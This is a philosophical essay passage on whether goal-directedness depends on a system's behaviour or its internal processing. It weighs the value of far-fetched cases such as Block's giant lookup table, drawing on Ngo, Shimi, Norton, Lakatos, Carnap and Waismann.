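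Shimi wondered at one point whether he and Ngo disagreed only about how to study goal-directedness. He took Ngo to mean that behaviour is what matters, but that it is very hard to extract the relevant information from it without assumptions about a system's cognition. Ngo had described cognition and behaviour as different levels of abstraction for the same pattern, and thought people were much better at reasoning about intentional systems than at classifying behaviour in the abstract. If that were their only disagreement, the Sokoban experiments would give Ngo some support, since they revealed plans that the network's moves alone had not established.

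But the experiments can't settle what goal-directedness consists in. The maze-solvers behave differently in the ring, and moderately trained and overtrained rats may behave differently when the food loses its value. On the behavioural account, the systems' different policies can explain why they differ in goal-directedness, and on the structural account, their different processing can explain it.

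To choose between the accounts, we would need two systems that behave identically on every input. If somebody could copy the Sokoban network's complete policy into a lookup table, the table would make the same moves on every board, but it would have no plan for researchers to find or change. Both sides already accept that only the network plans, so they would still disagree about whether the table is any less goal-directed.

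## Whether extreme cases should fix a concept

Nobody will ever copy a general agent's complete policy into a table, so whether such a table would have the agent's goals is a question about an imaginary case. Ngo thought in 2020 that this case should have no influence on the concept of goal-directedness. He said that arguments about an infinite limit often mislead people about finite systems. He also thought that nobody is likely ever to know that two generally intelligent systems behave exactly alike and yet judge that their cognition differs in goal-directedness, and that a situation so remote from experience shouldn't shape everyday concepts.

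### An ideal reasoner that doesn't reason

Ngo gives a fuller version of this argument in *Against strong bayesianism*. He criticises the view that one mathematical ideal of rationality should guide how we think about less capable reasoners. The ideal comes from *Bayes' rule*, which states how much new evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Ngo discusses an ideal reasoner called a *Solomonoff inductor*, which represents every way the universe could be as a computer program. When new evidence arrives, it works out how each of these universes develops up to that moment and favours the ones that fit the evidence.

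Ngo says this means simulating every logically possible universe, which nobody does when they think. He warns that an "idealised version" of a process may be a different type of thing from the process itself, especially when the ideal is too complicated to imagine. He thinks the same of a table that stores the best action for every situation. It gives the right answers without reasoning, and he suspects it attracts attention because people can prove things about it.

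In an invented dialogue, Alice tries to become more like an ideal reasoner. The ideal reasoner never needs to reconsider old evidence, because it has already drawn every conclusion from it, and it gains nothing from predicting the results of experiments. Alice therefore proposes to stop doing either, and her friend Bob has to talk her out of it. People predict results partly to stop themselves from inventing explanations afterwards, a weakness the ideal reasoner doesn't have.

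In reply to a reader, Ngo compared calling people "boundedly rational" to studying real animals as limited versions of infinitely large ones. The reader agreed that many idealised models may be useless, but had found Bayesian models helpful for studying how agents bargain and come into conflict. The reader's approach seems better than a general rule about ideals, because it requires people to show what a particular ideal is good for.

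In the first version of his essay, Ngo also criticised Block for relying on such an unrealistic machine. A commenter replied that Block's argument doesn't require the machine to exist in any world with our laws of physics, and that Block, like Ngo, had concluded that the machine behaves intelligently without thinking. Ngo agreed and removed the criticism, but still maintained that we can learn little about AI from the table.

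Ngo thus agrees with Block about the lookup table, which makes part of his argument less useful against Shimi. Calling the table a different type of thing from an agent assumes that processing determines what type of thing a system is. If goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, as Shimi thinks, then a table and a planner with the same policy are equally goal-directed. Ngo's point about remoteness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which of the two systems has a goal.

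### A rocket near the speed of light

Ngo illustrated his point about limits with an analogy he called somewhat strained. Someone building a rocket uses the concept of length to check that the parts will fit. A critic objects that the engine and a door handle would be equally long if both were moving at the speed of light, so the builder needs a concept of length that still works at that speed. The builder can obviously ignore this objection.

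According to special relativity, an object of length *L*₀ that moves past an observer at speed *v* has, for that observer, the length

*L* = *L*₀ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

in the direction of travel, where *c* is the speed of light. For an engine 5 metres long and a handle 10 centimetres long, this gives:

| Speed | Engine | Handle | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at rest | 5 m | 0.1 m | 4.9 m | 50 to 1 |
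| 0.99*c* | 0.71 m | 0.014 m | 0.69 m | 50 to 1 |
| 0.999999*c* | 7.1 mm | 0.14 mm | 6.9 mm | 50 to 1 |

The engine remains fifty times as long as the handle at every speed a rocket could reach. The formula makes their lengths equal only at *v* = *c*, where both are zero, and nothing with mass can travel that fast. Somebody riding in the rocket would measure the engine as 5 metres long and the handle as 10 centimetres at any speed.

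The tic-tac-toe table matches its planner's behaviour exactly with only 4,520 entries, without needing a limit. The difference in processing also remains as tables get larger, because the planner still searches and the table still looks up its moves. The analogy would fit better if every finite table behaved differently from its planner and only an infinite one matched. It supports ignoring cases that can't occur, but doesn't show that identical behaviour with different processing occurs only in the limit.

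Physicists have also learned from impossible cases. Albert Einstein recalled that at sixteen he imagined chasing a beam of light. If he caught up with it, he should see a light wave standing still, but neither experience nor the accepted theory of electromagnetism seemed to allow that. He later saw the beginnings of special relativity in this puzzle. The case was useful because it exposed a conflict between principles that physicists were already applying to ordinary light.

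### When a limit can be trusted

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives a more exact way to tell a useful limit from a misleading one. He distinguishes the value a property approaches along a series of systems (the *limit property*) from the value it has in the system the series approaches (the *limit system*), and the two can differ.

In one of his examples, somebody stretches a ball of radius 1 into a capsule, a cylinder with a half-ball at each end. If the cylinder has length *a*, the ratio of surface area to volume is

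(2π*a* + 4π) / (π*a* + 4π/3),

which approaches 2 as *a* grows. The capsule itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is also 2. But one could instead stretch the whole ball evenly into an ellipsoid, a shape like a long, thin rugby ball. It too approaches an infinite cylinder of radius 1, while its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. For the ellipsoid, *a* is the distance from the centre to either tip.

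| Shape | Ratio when *a* = 10 | Ratio when *a* = 100 | Limit of the ratios | Ratio of the infinite cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Ellipsoid | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2 |

The infinite cylinder is a good guide to long capsules but a poor guide to long ellipsoids. Studying the cylinder alone can't reveal this, because it is the same cylinder in both cases. One has to check whether the property in question approaches the cylinder's as the finite shapes get longer. Sometimes there is no limit system. A ball's ratio of surface area to volume approaches zero as the ball grows, but there is no infinitely large ball, since every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from the centre.

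Norton gives an example from physics, a row of weights joined by springs. Any finite row conserves energy, but an infinite row can start moving by itself. This is a clear case of Ngo's warning that an idealised version can be a different type of thing from the original.

Norton's distinction also helps with a commenter's defence of the Solomonoff inductor. The commenter compared it to the *Carnot engine*, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Writing thermodynamic equations on a car engine won't improve it, but a good engine designer should still know about Carnot's. The commenter likewise expected a good AI designer to know about the inductor.

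A Carnot engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin turns 1 − 300/600 = 50% of the heat into work. In a real engine, the working gas must be slightly cooler than the heat source and slightly hotter than the surroundings for heat to flow. If each gap is 10 kelvin, the efficiency is at most 1 − 310/590, or about 47.5%. With gaps of 1 kelvin it can reach 49.7%, but heat then flows only about a tenth as fast, so the engine delivers much less power. Reaching 50% would require no gap at all, and then no heat would flow and the engine would do nothing, but 50% is still a useful limit on what real engines can achieve. Norton uses thermodynamically reversible processes, the kind a Carnot engine needs, to illustrate how people mistake such approximations for infinite systems.

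A perfect table can be useful in the same way. Chess players can check their endgame moves against a tablebase, because no player can do better than perfect play. But this checks only the quality of the moves. Even if AI designs improved until they made the same predictions as a Solomonoff inductor, as the commenter expected, they might never work like one.

We can also apply Norton's test to the tables. Suppose we make a complete table for an agent's first step, then for its first two steps, and so on. Every table matches the agent exactly and does no searching. An infinite table with an entry for every finite history would do the same, so in these respects it is as good a guide to the finite tables as the cylinder is to the capsules. But each finite table has a longest look-up time, which is the time it takes to reach its furthest entry. An infinite table spread through space has no longest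 look-up time, so for any deadline, some of its replies would come too late.

How far we should trust the infinite table thus depends on what we want to learn from it. Norton makes a similar point about a clay brick, which can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not whether it floats. Ngo's warning is right about the speed of tables, the resources they need, or how anyone could make them, but it gives no reason to doubt that a table can act like a planner without planning.

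### Bad law and great mathematics

The commenter who defended Block also wrote that edge cases "make bad law, but they make great mathematics", and that philosophy is more like mathematics, though the commenter admitted that some parts of it are more like law. A court that shapes a rule to suit one very unusual case may produce bad results in ordinary ones. But mathematicians often make claims about every object of a certain kind, and one strange object can refute such a claim.

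But even in mathematics, a strange object may not settle what a word should mean. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Imre Lakatos discussed Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square picture frame made of four mitred pieces of wood has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

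A mathematician could conclude that the formula fails for some polyhedra, or could refuse to call the frame a polyhedron, which Lakatos called *monster-barring*. The frame shows that we can't keep both the formula and the broad use of "polyhedron", but it doesn't show which to give up. Likewise, the planner and the table prove that systems with the same policy can differ in their processing, but they can't by themselves settle whether "goal-directed" should depend on a system's policy or its processing.

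### Whether anyone was offering a definition

Ngo suggested that he and Shimi stop using the word "definition", and later said he still didn't know what Shimi meant by it or why they needed one. How much an extreme case matters depends on what a definition is meant to be and why one is needed.

In philosophy, an *analysis* of a concept states what falls under it in every possible case. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of "bachelor". If the word means an unmarried man of marriageable age, then every such man is a bachelor in any possible world, including worlds with different physics. A single coherent counterexample refutes an analysis, however far-fetched, so Block's lookup-table machine only had to be logically possible.

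Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had used such a table against Turing in 1956. They read him as defining thinking as success in his test, and pointed out that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would succeed without thinking in the ordinary sense. Copeland replies that Turing never offered a definition. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called success in the test a criterion for thinking, and allowed that a machine might think but fail because it thought very differently from a person. He said in a radio broadcast two years later that he didn't want to define thinking, as Proudfoot recounts in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

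Copeland reads Turing as claiming only that, in our world, whatever does well in the game thinks. The table shows that this claim would be false in a very different world, where a machine could store and search an astronomically large list. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot concluded in 2009 that the table matters only if Turing meant to define thinking. McDermott agrees that Turing did not, but says he doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make.

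An imagined counterexample need not make a sign unreliable in our world. Doctors can treat spontaneous breathing as a sure sign of life, even though we can imagine a world full of breathing dummies. But McDermott's doubt raises the question of why passing the test should be a reliable sign in our world. If the reason is that no list of replies could pass here, then a machine that passes must be working out its replies in some other way. Passing is then evidence about how the machine processes information, which fits the structural account at least as well as the behavioural one.

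Turing seems to have had practical limits in mind. In the broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman said that a computer could find the best chess move by analysing every variation, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty". Proudfoot, following Copeland, takes his remarks to suggest a reply to the lookup table, namely that nobody could build it and that, if somebody did, it would take years to answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some theorists consider it mathematically impossible for such a table to pass in the actual world.

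A rough calculation supports Turing. If each of the 10^100 or so entries in the simple 100-step agent's table took up only the space of one atom, and we ignore gravity, the table would fill a ball with a radius of about 14 million light years. Some replies would therefore take millions of years to arrive, so the table wouldn't behave like the agent if response time counts as behaviour.

Someone could make a similarly modest claim about goals, such as that any system in our world that reliably brings about an outcome in widely varied circumstances has a goal. Neither table is a counterexample to this claim, because the giant table can't exist and the tic-tac-toe table covers only one game. But Shimi's claim applies to any two systems with the same policy, whatever is inside them. If Shimi meant it as an analysis, Copeland's defence of Turing can't be used to defend a claim that general.

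Proudfoot has her own interpretation of Turing, who wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind. One person might consider a machine intelligent, while another who had discovered its rules would not. If having a goal were like this, two observers could watch the same game and disagree about whether the list-reading player had a goal, because only one of them had seen the list. Neither the player's complete policy nor its structure would settle the disagreement.

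### Choosing a concept for its use

Shimi may have been doing what Rudolf Carnap called *explication* rather than analysis. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap described explication as replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be reasonably similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as possible. By "fruitful" he meant that it should help people state many general laws.

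His example was the word "fish", which people once used for whales as well. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because the animals it groups together have more in common. This made the concept more useful to them, which was worth some loss of similarity to the older one. They didn't have to find a mistake in the older usage.

Shimi's aims look like Carnap's. He wanted to know whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed and whether making it less so would make it safer, and he said that the kind of definition he needed depended on those questions. The commenter who had objected to his argument with the words "foo" and "bar" suggested that he decide what sort of concept he wanted. If he wanted a general theory of goal-directedness, the commenter said, he should collect many examples and find what they have in common, but if he wanted to solve one or two particular problems,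 he might need something much less general.

An explication can be useful even if it gives odd results for giant lookup tables. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, for instance, has to give the same score to a planner and a table that reproduces its behaviour. A condition excluding such tables would complicate the formula, and nobody would ever use the condition on a table that large. Someone who found the measure useful could reasonably leave it unchanged, even if they were sure that the table had no goals.

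A structural concept can also be fruitful. For example, it lets us predict what would happen if somebody changed the sign of the planner's scores, which we can't do from the policy alone. The behavioural concept is more useful for comparing what two programs do when we can run both on every input in a simulator, while the structural one is more useful when we have seen a network act in only a few situations but can examine its internal workings. Carnap's approach would let researchers keep both concepts under different names, much as Xu distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic goal-directedness.

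So Ngo's advice to ignore remote cases is sensible for people who want an explication. But if they follow it, they can't reject a proposed concept just because it classifies a giant lookup table strangely, and this helps Shimi as much as Ngo.

### Cases the concept may leave undecided

Friedrich Waismann thought that the rules for using ordinary concepts don't cover every case. In *Verifiability* (1945), he imagined a creature that looks and acts like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He thought that no rule for using the word "cat" settles whether this creature is one, because nobody ever needed such a rule. He called this feature of concepts *open texture* and distinguished it from ordinary vagueness, such as existing disagreement about how many grains make a heap, because open texture causes problems only when something unforeseen happens.

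If "goal-directed" has open texture, there may be no fact about whether a giant lookup table is goal-directed. People learned to talk about goals from the examples of humans and animals, which usually have some inner state connected with what they are trying to get. They have never needed to decide whether the term applies to something that shows all the behaviour without the inner state. Shimi's principle and the argument that Block's machine has no goals would then both be answers to a question that the concept leaves open.

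This gives Ngo's view some support, but the concept also seems unsettled in much less exotic cases. People disagree about whether thermostats, spiders that hunt by rules of thumb, and programs that play tic-tac-toe from a list have goals, and leaving out giant lookup tables won't resolve those disagreements.

Other philosophers have distrusted far-fetched cases because they doubt people's judgements about them. In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes criticised thought experiments about personal identity, such as ones where people split in two like amoebae. She argued that a good experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. But if people regularly split, much else would have to change, including marriage, property and punishment. Unless somebody describes these changes, we don't know what we are imagining, and our reactions are weak evidence.

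Block's machine has a similar problem, because it could exist only in a universe where storage is practically unlimited and retrieval is almost immediate. Real animals and computers work things out partly because they can't store every answer beforehand. In Block's universe, people might look up much of what they do, and they might have developed a different concept of a goal. Wilkes's criticism doesn't apply to the tic-tac-toe table, because it fits on an ordinary computer.

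Tamar Szabó Gendler is less hostile to imaginary cases. She defends, for example, Galileo's argument against the idea that heavier objects fall faster. If that idea were true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together should also fall faster than the heavy one alone, because they weigh more. The stones are ordinary, and the argument works by finding a contradiction in what people believed about them.

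In *Thought Experiment* (2000), however, she warns against using exceptional cases to discover which features of a thing are essential, because such cases separate features that normally occur together. Our reactions to them are a good guide only if the concept depends on a fixed set of conditions that also guide how we apply it. Otherwise we may be reacting to whichever feature stands out in the story. Someone told about Aunt Bertha's persistent invitations may feel that the machine wants her nephew to visit, while someone told about tapes and string-matching may feel that it wants nothing. If the concept of a goal normally relies on both behaviour and inner states, neither reaction shows which of them is essential.

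### Whether the objection also applies to Shimi

Ngo's objection to Shimi also weakens the case for the structural account. If far-fetched pairs shouldn't shape the concept of goal-directedness, nobody can refute the behavioural account by pointing out that Aunt Bertha has a goal and her table doesn't. Ngo would need other evidence that processing matters, such as its usefulness for predicting what a system will do next.

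Shimi's original argument also relied on pairs of systems that behave identically. He thought that if such systems differed in goal-directedness, their safety would be harder to predict. If no such pair of general agents ever appears, this problem never arises. A structural concept could predict the safety of every AI system anyone will build, even if it gave the wrong prediction for an imaginary table. So Ngo's objection does rule out this use of remote pairs, though Shimi had already conceded that the argument probably failed.

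This doesn't show that the behavioural account is false. Shimi could drop the example of giant tables and still hold that goal-directedness depends only on a system's policy. The account would still treat a table and a planner with the same policy alike, but this would be a consequence of the account rather than a reason to accept it. If Ngo is also right that general agents with the same policy must have much the same cognition if they can actually be built, the two accounts may never disagree about any pair of general agents that people encounter.

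They can still disagree about simpler pairs that Ngo's objection doesn't cover, such as the two programs for the game with counters. Ngo could say that intuitions about such simple programs are too weak to settle much, since it is doubtful whether even the searching program wants to win.

Simple pairs don't clearly help Shimi either. Shah's intuition that only the tic-tac-toe planner has a goal conflicts with the behavioural account if the two players have the same policy. But his explanation, that only the planner would adapt to new rules, doesn't apply if both players have the ordinary rules built in, so people who still think that only the planner has a goal need another reason.
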